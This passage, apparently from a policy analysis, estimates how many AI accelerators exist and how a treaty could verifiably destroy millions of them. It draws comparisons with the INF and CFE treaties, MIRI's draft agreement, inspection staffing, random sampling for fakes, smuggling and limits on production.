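The jump from 2023 to 2024 is partly artificial, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. The data for the last quarter of 2025 also lack most of Nvidia's and Google's sales and all of AMD's. If that quarter matched the one before, the totals at the end of 2025 were about 22 million chips and 20.4 million H100-equivalents. The second figure is consistent with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of roughly 20 million.

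The number of chips sold has grown much more slowly than their computing power. On the same assumption about the last quarter, the five designers sold about 10.4 million accelerators in 2025, 23 percent more than in 2024, and their combined computing power was two and a half times as high. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds the same growth rate in the computing power sold each quarter since 2024. Crews would have to destroy chips rather than H100-equivalents, so their job is growing more slowly than computing power.

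The figures for 2026 need more guesswork. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The data behind the table give 12.6 million H100-equivalents for mid-2025, which implies about 33 million a year later. The 20 million H100-equivalents added would be about 14 million chips if the mix of models stayed as it was in the third quarter of 2025, or 8 million if every new chip was as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Adding these to the 16.6 million chips that designers had sold by mid-2025 gives the range of 25 to 31 million.

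Satariano, Mozur and colleagues give a lower number in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, "about 20 million AI chips", and say the total could reach 200 million by the end of 2028. They cite Epoch AI, and their 20 million matches its end-of-2025 total in H100-equivalents. The 2028 forecast is therefore probably in H100-equivalents too, which would put the number of physical chips well below 200 million.

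In the third quarter of 2025 the five designers sold 2.7 million accelerators, or about 29,000 a day. A programme that destroyed fewer than that a day while the factories kept running would not shrink the stock. For the same reason, the INF Treaty also banned production of the missiles it eliminated.

### How far to trust the counts

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. An equally uncertain American estimate of Soviet INF missiles would have ranged from about 1,200 to 2,800. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from these chips, and least confident about Amazon. Nvidia accounts for 46 percent of the accelerators in the table and 63 percent of their computing power, while Amazon accounts for 17 percent of the accelerators.

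These figures also count chips sold, including some that no longer exist. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator typically lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired chips. About 3.2 million of the accelerators in the table date from 2022 and 2023, and owners may have scrapped some of them. Under a treaty, a company that declared fewer chips than it had bought would need to prove that the rest were gone. The CFE Treaty's notifications similarly required evidence for tanks lost in accidents.

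Epoch AI's reference estimate for the end of 2025 is that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation, assuming installation takes three months. The other four million were in transit, at server assemblers or in unfinished buildings. Satellite images and electricity records would not reveal chips still in crates. The counts leave out chips from smaller designers and Nvidia's unsold inventory.

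The H100-equivalent is a rough measure of what a chip can do. Li also compared chips by how many requests they could handle at once when running AI agents, which depends on memory as well as arithmetic. By that measure the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in the same year, compared with 2.6 times in H100-equivalents. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of the world's computing power but 73 percent of its capacity for running agents, and one of the newest could do as much of this work as eight H200s. But the measure is theoretical, and in a test with a real model the newest Blackwell chip reached only about half the calculated speed.

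A treaty would have to choose its unit carefully, because owners would destroy their least useful chips first. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and Google's TPU v5e together make up 19 percent of the accelerators in the table but less than 4 percent of the computing power. A state told to destroy a fifth of its chips could pick models like these and lose very little computing power. The CFE Treaty limited this problem by setting separate targets for each class of weapon, though a state could still scrap its oldest tanks first.

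### Who has them, and where

AI accelerators are concentrated in far fewer hands than tanks ever were. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, most of it in chips of its own design. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), not counting smuggled chips, which one estimate puts at more than 100,000 for 2024 alone. Smaller cloud companies, xAI and other buyers owned the rest.

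The companies best known for AI often own few chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the five leading developers that add up to 6.1 million, or about 30 percent of the total sold. A rule aimed only at those five would miss most accelerators and would mostly affect the companies that rent chips to them.

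More than 70 percent of AI computing power is in the United States, and the share is rising, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI. The Soviet Union destroyed 69 percent of the missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty. If a chip treaty required every country to destroy all its AI chips, the United States would have to give up far more than its main rival, as the Soviet Union did.

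According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and roughly 700,000 by July 2026. The July 2026 site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, holds about a million accelerators if all of its chips are Amazon's Trainium2. That is some 20 times the number of weapons that all the CFE states reduced in 40 months.

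Much less is known about the small sites. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks individually hold only a minority of the world's stock, so nobody outside the industry can say what share is in clusters of a few hundred chips, which are the hardest to find. For each cluster size, the table gives an estimate of how easy such clusters are to find, taken from the draft agreement described below, and the number of them that would hold 1 percent of the mid-2026 stock. One percent is about 330,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the largest data centre in the world had in June 2025.

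| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How easy to find | Clusters holding 1% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 |
| 10,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence services | 33 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 330 |
| 100 | Starting to get difficult | 3,300 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | About 20,600 |

### What people have proposed

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty is published with notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Article V would gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where international inspectors could check that the chips were switched off or running only permitted work. Large data centres could stay where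 they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

The institute treats destruction as a fallback if monitoring fails, and does not propose a schedule or method for it. Gathering the chips together would make them easier to destroy if a state persisted in breaking the agreement, a case the draft covers in a later article. According to the notes, current chips have such limited security features that gathering them is the only feasible option short of destroying all existing stocks.

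The 16-chip threshold comes from the draft's limits on training. It would allow small training runs, supervise medium ones and ban any that used 10²⁴ arithmetic operations or more. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and the notes assume that a cluster would achieve half its peak speed:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

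By this calculation, 16 H100s would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where supervision would begin, and two years to reach the banned level. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs, but a banned one would be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Under the notes, the threshold could be lowered to eight.

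The same threshold means very different numbers of chips for different models. These figures use Epoch AI's conversion rates.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents each | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 107 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 81 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 51 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 24 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 21 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 17 |
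| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 7 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 7 |

Accelerators usually come eight to a server. Two H100 servers would be exactly at the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and therefore exempt, while a single B200 server, at about 20, would be covered. A cluster of 106 H20s would also be exempt, although it has about eight times as much memory as 16 H100s. It would be slow at training but good at running a finished model for many users, so the threshold suits the institute's aim of stopping training better than it would suit a limit on use.

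The notes also discuss a staged approach. Chips in data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared and collected within ten days, those in data centres above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and so on for smaller ones. This would give inspectors time to build up capacity, as the CFE Treaty's yearly targets did, but it would also give states time to hide chips in smaller places.

Other proposals would leave chips where they are and rely on controls built into the hardware, which could report or restrict what a chip is doing. Aarne and colleagues (2024) estimated that such controls would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand a capable government that feared being caught, though weaker versions might be ready in months. More than a year later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take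 two to five years. It thought owners could retrofit existing chips in another one or two years if someone was already tracking the chips. If these estimates are right, they are a reason to lock chips away rather than destroy them, since stored chips can be retrofitted later.

Governments have mostly argued over who may buy AI accelerators, and there is no well-known government proposal to destroy them. The United States, for example, tightened controls on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, but by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200 there.

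### What destruction has to achieve

The CFE Treaty's general standard was that nobody should be able to restore a weapon for military use. A workable version for accelerators is that restoring a chip, or building another from its parts, should be harder than buying a new one. The valuable parts come from very few factories, which inspectors could watch as the Americans watched the missile plant at Votkinsk. If nothing useful survives destruction, anyone who wants computing power would have to get new parts from those factories.

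An accelerator's parts differ greatly in value. In the version of the H100 built for large servers, the processor is one piece of silicon, or die, of about eight square centimetres with 80 billion transistors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each about a centimetre across, sit next to it on a shared silicon base. The die, memory and base together form a package. Solder joins the package to a circuit board that holds the connectors and power regulators, and a heat sink covers the top. Nvidia's B200 has two dies and eight memory stacks.

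A state could cheaply salvage the heat sinks, connectors and power components. These are ordinary goods that arms control would not require anyone to destroy, and several CFE states similarly kept the wings of their aircraft. Memory is different because only three companies make most of it, and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024. Memory also helps explain the gap between Li's two growth rates, since it is one of the main reasons new chips run AI agents so much faster than their arithmetic alone would suggest.

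Official standards for destroying electronics were written to protect data. The American guidelines for wiping storage media, NIST Special Publication 800-88, describe three levels: clearing, purging and destroying. Destroying a device makes its data unrecoverable even in a laboratory and leaves the device unable to store anything. The methods include shredding, pulverising, melting and burning. For classified solid-state storage, the National Security Agency asks for fragments of about 2 millimetres.

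Accelerators do not need to be broken as finely as storage chips, whose fragments may still hold readable data. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the files of a trained model sit on ordinary storage drives elsewhere in the building. A fragment of a processor can't compute anything, so it is enough that no valuable part survives whole. Since a memory stack is about a centimetre across, limiting fragments to 5 millimetres would guarantee that every stack and every die had broken, with some margin.

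Three methods could do this:

- **Crushing** in a press breaks a large die easily and leaves a wreck that inspectors can still recognise. But pressure may fall unevenly, and a memory stack beside the die could come through intact.
- **Shredding** depends on the size of the pieces. Many recycling shredders produce pieces several centimetres long, large enough to contain a whole memory stack, so the crew would need a second, finer pass.
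- **Smelting** leaves nothing to reuse except metal. Copper smelters already take circuit boards to recover copper, gold and palladium, usually after shredding. The chips would have to travel to the smelter, with inspectors following them, and the plant would need permission for its fumes, as the Army needed a permit to burn rocket motors at Pueblo.

### Three possible definitions

The easiest rule to carry out would count an accelerator as destroyed once a crew had cut its circuit board, say through the connectors and power supply. Such damage would also be the easiest to undo, because a workshop can heat the solder, lift off the package and mount it on another board. Chinese workshops already do something close to this with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, moving the processor to a new board with twice the memory. Cutting a board would therefore be like taking a missile launcher apart at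 its joints, which the INF Treaty forbade. Blowing fuses inside the chip might be harder to reverse, but an inspector could not see the damage and would have to trust a test designed by the owner or the manufacturer.

Requiring the processor die to be broken is a much better rule. A die with 80 billion transistors cannot be repaired once it is broken, so the accelerator can no longer compute and only a chip factory can make a replacement. The rule would have to require a fracture right across the die, because a small drilled hole would lead to disputes over whether the chip might still work with fewer processing units. Nvidia already sells the H100 with only 132 of its 144 main processing units switched on, to allow for manufacturing faults. The heat sink would have to come off first so that inspectors could see the die.

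The memory would survive, however. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, and each has at least five stacks of memory, for a total of more than 21 million. Removing a stack without ruining it is difficult, because thousands of tiny connections attach it to the base, and a buyer would have to test each salvaged stack. But if even one in ten could be reused, the two million stacks would be enough for about 270,000 new accelerators with eight each. A state that could make processors but was short of memory would gain from this kind of disarmament. Whether this is a serious danger depends on how well salvage works, which a cheap trial on scrapped chips could show before negotiators chose a rule.

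Destroying both the die and the memory closes that route and leaves only metal and ordinary components. It requires fine shredding or smelting, or a press with a separate check on every stack. Owners would also lose everything they might have sold, and would probably push for a cheaper rule, as Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Germany did over tanks. One compromise would be to break every die in front of inspectors and let the owner hand the memory to a monitored store for use in permitted chips. The INF Treaty similarly let each side remove its warheads and guidance systems before destroying a missile. Unlike shredding, though, this would require guarding the stored memory for years.

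A stricter definition that required shredding would also make accelerators far harder to count than the dismantled tanks at Dabrowa Gornicza, since 5-millimetre fragments have no serial numbers and a state could shred cheap graphics cards instead. Inspectors would have to identify each chip while it was whole, preferably by running it, and then keep it in sight until it entered the shredder. They would also need a counting rule like the INF Treaty's, under which a missile's longest stage counted as the whole missile. The obvious unit is the package, however many dies it contains, because a crew can separate boards, servers and racks but can't easily divide a package without breaking it.

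## How fast could millions of accelerators be destroyed in front of inspectors?

Suppose a treaty required its members to destroy 10 million accelerators, a little over a third of the number that probably existed by mid-2026. At the INF Treaty's average pace of 2.6 missiles a day, the job would take about 10,500 years. At the CFE Treaty's 39 weapons a day, it would take about 700.

Both figures are poor guides to how fast accelerators could be destroyed, because the members of both treaties worked to deadlines rather than as fast as they could. Soviet crews at Saryozek destroyed missiles more than three times as fast as crews at Kapustin Yar, largely because their deadline came sooner, and the saws at Davis-Monthan ran on about one day in 27. The weapons were also big, and some were dangerous. Crews had to burn rocket motors on a stand and keep their distance, whereas an accelerator contains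 no fuel or explosive and a technician can carry it by hand.

### Counting by weight

Weight is a fairer basis for comparison, because it reflects how much material a crew has to move, cut or burn. An SS-20 weighed about 37 tonnes at launch, and all the solid-fuel and cruise missiles under the INF Treaty came to roughly 35,000 tonnes. The 18,295 tanks reduced under the CFE Treaty would come to about 660,000 tonnes if each weighed as much as a T-54, which is 36 tonnes. Nvidia lists its own eight-chip H100 server at about 130 kilograms, or 16 kilograms per accelerator, so 10 million accelerators and the servers around them would weigh about 163,000 tonnes, a quarter of the weight of the tanks.

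| Basis | Time at the INF pace | Time at the CFE pace |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 10,500 years | 700 years |
| Weight | 13 years | 10 months |

The CFE figure by weight overstates the pace, because states converted some of those tanks or put them on display. A crew that cut a section out of a turret ring also handled far less than 36 tonnes of steel. But even at a fifth of that pace, destroying the accelerators would take about four years.

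Under the definition that requires crews to break the processor and its memory, they could also unscrew the accelerator modules and send the rest of each server, which is most of its weight, to an ordinary recycler. At an assumed 2 kilograms per module with its heat sink, 10 million modules would weigh 20,000 tonnes. The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, by the United Nations' count, so even whole servers would add only about a quarter of one percent to a year's waste.

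### What a three-year programme would need

The machines' speed depends on weight, but inspectors have to account for every item. To finish in three years, as under the INF Treaty, crews would have to destroy about 9,100 accelerators a day, including weekends. That is about 1,140 eight-chip servers, or 127 of Nvidia's largest racks, which hold 72 accelerators each.

The choice of witnessed unit, the object that an inspector checks and sees destroyed, changes the inspectors' job far more than the crews'. On his first CFE reduction inspection, Lieutenant Colonel Fiser recorded the numbers of 14 howitzers in 20 minutes. At that rate, an inspector working six hours a day would record about 250 numbers daily.

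| Witnessed unit | Units a day | Inspectors needed to record the numbers | What they would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 9,100 | 36 | That the chip works and matches its number |
| Server | 1,140 | 5 | Also that all eight accelerators are inside |
| Rack | 127 | 1 | Also that all 72 are inside |

Counting by rack requires almost no paperwork, but an owner could remove half the accelerators from each rack beforehand and keep them. Counting by chip prevents this, and 36 people is a small staff. Someone has to open the server to read a chip's serial number by eye. A running server can also list its accelerators' serial numbers through software, but the owner controls that software, so inspectors would have to check some of the listed numbers against the chips themselves.

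The time that a whole programme takes depends on how many sites work at once and how much each one handles:

years needed = stock ÷ (number of sites × accelerators per site per day × working days a year)

Each accelerator has to come out of its server, be recorded by an inspector and go through a shredder. The slowest of these steps limits the site's pace, so the middle term is the smallest of the three daily capacities. The table shows a cautious case and an ambitious one. Both assume that a crew of two can remove the modules from one server per hour, that everyone works six productive hours a day, and that inspectors record every chip at Fiser's speed. The shredding rates are also assumptions, and are deliberately low. A large industrial shredder can process several tonnes an hour, but it produces coarse pieces, and grinding modules down to 5 millimetres is slower.

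| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10 | 25 |
| Removal crews per site | 10 | 50 |
| Accelerators removed per site per day | 480 | 2,400 |
| Inspectors recording numbers per site | 2 | 10 |
| Accelerators recorded per site per day | 504 | 2,520 |
| Shredding capacity per site | 250 kg an hour | 1,000 kg an hour |
| Accelerators shredded per site per day | 750 | 3,000 |
| Working days a year | 250 | 300 |
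| Time for 10 million accelerators | 8.3 years | Under 7 months |

In both cases, removing the modules from the servers is the slowest step, and the shredder has spare capacity. Removal is also the easiest step to speed up, because it employs only 200 people worldwide in the low case and 2,500 in the high case. Meeting a three-year deadline would require 28 sites of the low type or five of the high type.

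Some evidence suggests the range is realistic. xAI says it added the second 100,000 accelerators at its Memphis data centre in 92 days, or about 1,100 a day at one site. Removing accelerators should be quicker than installing them, because nobody has to connect and test them. However, xAI's pace did not include time for foreign inspectors to follow each accelerator.

The chips are also not spread evenly across sites, as an even division of the work assumes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built by Amazon and Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 accelerators between them in January 2026. If each held half, a low-case crew would need more than five years to clear one of them, and a high-case crew about 11 months. The biggest sites would therefore need the biggest crews, or would have to ship part of their stock elsewhere.

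### Finding the chips

Crews can destroy only chips that have been declared or found. Under the INF Treaty, the initial check of declared missiles took 60 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, allows 120 days to locate every cluster above the 16-chip threshold and bring it into a monitored facility. States would search using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence. If destruction began only after those 120 days, crews would have to destroy about 10,200 accelerators a day instead of 9,100 to finish within three years. That delay would be manageable, so the greater worry is the chips that the search misses.

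Estimates of how much it would miss vary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, in which the United States and China would move their accelerators into data centres that each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group thinks governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in huge buildings that use as much power as a city and the rest can be found through manufacturers' customer records. Rodriguez and Cox say the same plan relies on about 99 percent of the relevant computing power being in large data centres that states can declare.

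The smuggling record is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose track of. In one of the cases behind the estimate, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found about 86,000, leaving more than a third unaccounted for even though Nvidia had the sales records.

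Most smuggled chips probably sit in Chinese data centres that Beijing could find and declare if it wanted to, so a treaty could still cover them. Not all the allegations have been proved in court, and the estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. But the Megaspeed case does show that an inspector cannot tell from sales records alone where a chip is now.

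Public information will not fill the gap either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a data set of more than 500 systems and estimates that these hold only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and it repeatedly failed to notice undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting. The agency later gained wider rights to follow up suspicions at other sites, and Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats checking declared chips and searching for undeclared ones as separate tasks that need separate methods.

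The size of the miss matters more as the cuts deepen:

share of stock left = (1 − hidden share) × (1 − share of declared chips destroyed) + hidden share

If owners hide 3 percent of their accelerators and destroy half of what they declare, 51.5 percent of the stock survives, which is close to the treaty's target of 50 percent. If they destroy 90 percent of what they declare, 12.7 percent survives, more than a quarter above the target of 10 percent. If they destroy everything they declare, only the hidden 3 percent remains worldwide.

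### Getting the chips to the shredder

Transport would not limit the pace of a programme of this size. The 1,140 servers due each day would weigh about 148 tonnes, which is eight lorry loads by weight and perhaps twice that in practice, because servers are bulky. If crews removed the modules first, one lorry could carry each day's modules.

Tracking the load is harder. The owner's staff could swap crates on the way, so someone the other side trusts would have to seal the crates, follow them and check the seals on arrival. It would be simplest to bring the shredder to the data centre. This would also avoid a transit period like the INF Treaty's, which gave missile units up to 25 days to reach the elimination site. If a site had too few chips to justify a machine, the owner would have to send them to a larger site. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI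 Development* (2025) describes how companies could document each transfer of chips and components between holders. It also proposes that inspectors count the chips at each data centre and install cameras, so that declared chips could not leave unnoticed.

That kind of inspection needs no new technology. MIRI staff judge in their *Summary* of the paper that visits to count chips and look for tampering could begin almost immediately. The obstacle is that companies would not want foreign officials walking through rooms that contain their models and customers' data. Baker expects this objection to be manageable, given that the two superpowers once told each other where their missile bases were. It is also easier to handle for destruction than for monitoring. An inspector checking how a company uses its chips has to get close to running machines, while one witnessing destruction can wait in a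 shed outside until the owner's technicians bring the modules over, wiped and unplugged.

Under *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, if inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off and inspectors must keep verifying that it stays off. A destruction treaty could apply the same rule on its first day to all the chips awaiting destruction. They would then stop being useful years before the last one was destroyed, so a slow programme would do less harm. The INF Treaty's early collection of shorter-range missiles at the elimination sites had a similar effect.

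However, a switched-off accelerator still works, and its owner could have it running again within days if the treaty collapsed. The inspectors would notice, but by then that might not help much.

### Matching the numbers

Inspectors under the CFE Treaty matched serial numbers on the wreckage to a list made before the work began. Chips offer the same starting point. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international register of chips, points out that most manufacturers of AI accelerators already give each device a serial number. The MIRI draft would put every covered chip on such a register. It would also treat a scrapped chip as working until somebody had certified its destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by claiming to have thrown them away.

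A register of 10 million entries would contain mistakes. If 1 percent of the entries had a wrong digit, model or address, inspectors would face 100,000 discrepancies. If each took an hour to settle, as the puzzle over training missiles did at Davis-Monthan, they would need 100,000 hours, or three years' work for 22 people. That is manageable, but it would take up a good part of the inspectors' time. The total would depend on how carefully companies kept their records before anyone considered a treaty.

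Deliberate fraud is harder to catch. An owner could put genuine serial-number labels on processors that had failed the manufacturer's tests. Recent accelerators also contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove the chip's identity to a remote computer, but according to MIRI's summary, present security features would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it elsewhere. The most reliable check is therefore to run a demanding calculation on the accelerator, because a dud would fail and a weaker chip would take too long.

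If that test took half an hour per chip, testing all 10 million would take 5 million hours, the work of more than 1,100 inspectors for three years. Inspectors would have to test a sample instead.

### How far a sample can go

Suppose that 1 percent of the chips an owner presents are fakes, and that inspectors pick chips at random to test. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that every one of *n* picks is genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

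chance of catching at least one fake = 1 − (1 − share of fakes)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are fake, testing 299 chosen at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. The same 299 tests work almost as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a bigger country.

| Share of fakes | Fakes among 10 million chips | Tests for 95 percent odds | Testing time at half an hour each |
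|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 29 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

Even the work in the last row would take one inspector only about ten years, or occupy three or four people for the length of the programme. The 299 tests, by contrast, are a weak safeguard by themselves. An owner who substituted fakes and kept 10,000 genuine accelerators, enough for a sizeable data centre, would go undetected about three times out of four.

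Inspectors could not draw one sample for the whole programme, because the chips would arrive in batches and the owner would shred each batch before the next appeared. The owner could put all the fakes in a few batches, so inspectors would need to sample every batch. If the programme ran as 1,000 batches of 10,000 chips, they would need 299,000 tests to have the same odds of catching fakes in each one. That is 150,000 hours of work, or about 33 inspectors for three years. With the staff who handle discrepancies and record numbers, the total is still around 100 people.

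The number of sites probably matters more than any of this arithmetic. INF teams at elimination sites usually had about ten members. Ten people at each of 28 sites would mean 280 on duty at any time, about three times the 87 Americans Lajoie had in the Soviet Union on the day of his 1989 talk. Inspectors also need rest, travel and replacements, so each side would need perhaps twice that many in total.

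The CFE Treaty's cheaper pattern, a short visit before the work and another after it, would not suit shredded chips because the second team would have no serial numbers to read. Inspectors could partly solve this by sealing each tested batch in a container, filming the shredder and weighing what comes out. A thousand 2-kilogram modules should give two tonnes of fragments, and a shortfall would show that something had not gone in. Weighing would not reveal a swap for scrap of equal weight, so the seals and cameras matter more than the scales.

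Random testing also has blind spots that more tests would not remove:

- It covers only the chips that owners present. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China could stay hidden while every test came back clean.
- It works only if the inspectors choose. An owner who decides which crate to open first can steer them towards genuine chips.
- It checks a chip at one moment, and anyone who can reach the batch between the test and the shredder can replace it.
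- It treats every fake as proof of cheating. If 1 percent of an honest owner's chips have simply broken down, 299 tests will turn up about three dead ones.

Accelerators break, so innocent failures would be common. A treaty would have to specify how many dead chips inspectors should expect and require owners to declare them separately. Otherwise every batch would lead to an accusation. It would also help if inspectors recorded only the facts and left governments to judge them, as they did under the INF treaty.

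### Whether the factories keep running

Crews on a three-year programme would destroy 9,100 accelerators a day. The five main designers sold about 29,000 a day in the third quarter of 2025. If factories kept producing at that rate, the world's stock would still grow by about 20,000 accelerators a day.

The comparison is worse when measured in computing power. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart based on shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google at 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei at 579,000 combined, a total of about 4.5 million in three months. At that rate, factories would take less than six months to replace ten million accelerators with the average computing power of those sold since 2022, or about 8.7 million H100-equivalents.

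Faster shredding would not be enough if factories kept producing accelerators. World AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes an Epoch AI estimate with a margin of six to eight months. At that rate, factories add as much capacity in seven months as the whole world had at the start of that period. If every accelerator were destroyed overnight and production continued as before, the world would therefore regain its original capacity in seven months. Under Li's more recent estimate that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, this would take nearly nine months.

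So a treaty that destroyed chips without limiting production would gain less time than it took to carry out. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning production as well. A ban on producing accelerators would face the same difficulty the Americans had at Votkinsk, because the factories that make processors for AI accelerators also make them for phones. But an accelerator is easier to tell from a phone chip than an SS-20 was from an SS-25. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest looking for a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and for circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, though they warn that designs would change.

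Inspectors would have few factories to watch. According to the same notes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three of its plants use the process that most AI chips depend on. The Dutch company ASML builds all the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The notes propose starting with the memory makers and the processor plants, then following the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Scher and Thiergart would add audits of each factory's inventory, which would help show whether wafers were being diverted.

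MIRI's draft would nonetheless let production continue, provided that every new chip went to a monitored site, because a ban would prevent the many harmless uses of chips. It would restrict sales of chip-making machines more tightly than sales of chips, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory can make new ones for much longer, and a state might build an industry as a treaty member and then withdraw. If monitoring or preventing smuggling proved impossible, the fallback in the notes is a complete ban on new AI chips.

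A treaty meant to reduce the stock would naturally start by halting production, since it makes little sense to destroy old accelerators while monitored new ones arrive at three times the rate. David Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) argues for removing the chips and the most advanced factories together, and warns that this will become harder as more countries learn to build such factories. Closing factories would also make destruction less urgent. An accelerator typically lasts three to six years, so without replacements much of the stock would wear out during a slow programme. That lifetime is a lower limit, because owners would probably keep their chips running longer if they could not buy new ones.

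### Keeping either side from gaining midway

Even with production stopped, one side might get ahead during a three-year programme. The INF negotiators addressed this with interim ceilings measured in warheads, and accelerators would need similar ceilings measured in computing power.

The United States and China would start with far more unequal stocks than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. The United States has more than 70 percent of AI computing power, or about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 1.3 million from legal purchases and its own production, plus 660,000 from smugglers. If both countries destroyed the same number of chips each month, China would run out while the United States still had most of its stock, and Beijing would not agree to that. Equal percentages are more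 plausible because they keep the ratio between the declared stocks constant.

Cutting declared stocks does not reduce a hidden one, though. The table shows, in millions of H100-equivalents, what would happen if both countries cut their declared stocks by the same percentage while China hid all its smuggled chips.

| Share of declared stock destroyed | United States | China, declared | China, including hidden chips |
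|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The hidden chips would make little difference for most of the programme. China would draw level with the United States only at about 95 percent destruction, and at 99 percent it would have almost five times as much computing power. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that China declares none of its smuggled chips, American intelligence finds none of them and no American company hides chips of its own. China would have a similar worry. If American owners hid the 1.5 percent that Plan A's forecasters think nobody could trace, they would keep 210,000 H100-equivalents after everyone else had supposedly finished destroying theirs.

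The last few percent therefore carry most of the risk, and a cautious schedule would slow down at that point to give the searches more time. The INF Treaty could eliminate every missile it covered partly because missiles that nobody could test or train with would lose their value. But a hidden cluster of accelerators would become more useful to its owner as rival clusters were destroyed.

Cheating could also stop the programme partway through. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, discusses a different use of destruction, in which each country would put its data centres where the other could wreck them in response to a breach. Forethought doubts that the victim of a breach would retaliate, because it would lose its own data centres and still be behind. Likewise, a government that caught its rival hiding chips would have good reason to stop shredding its own,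 so each stage has to leave both sides in a position they could accept if the programme ended that day.

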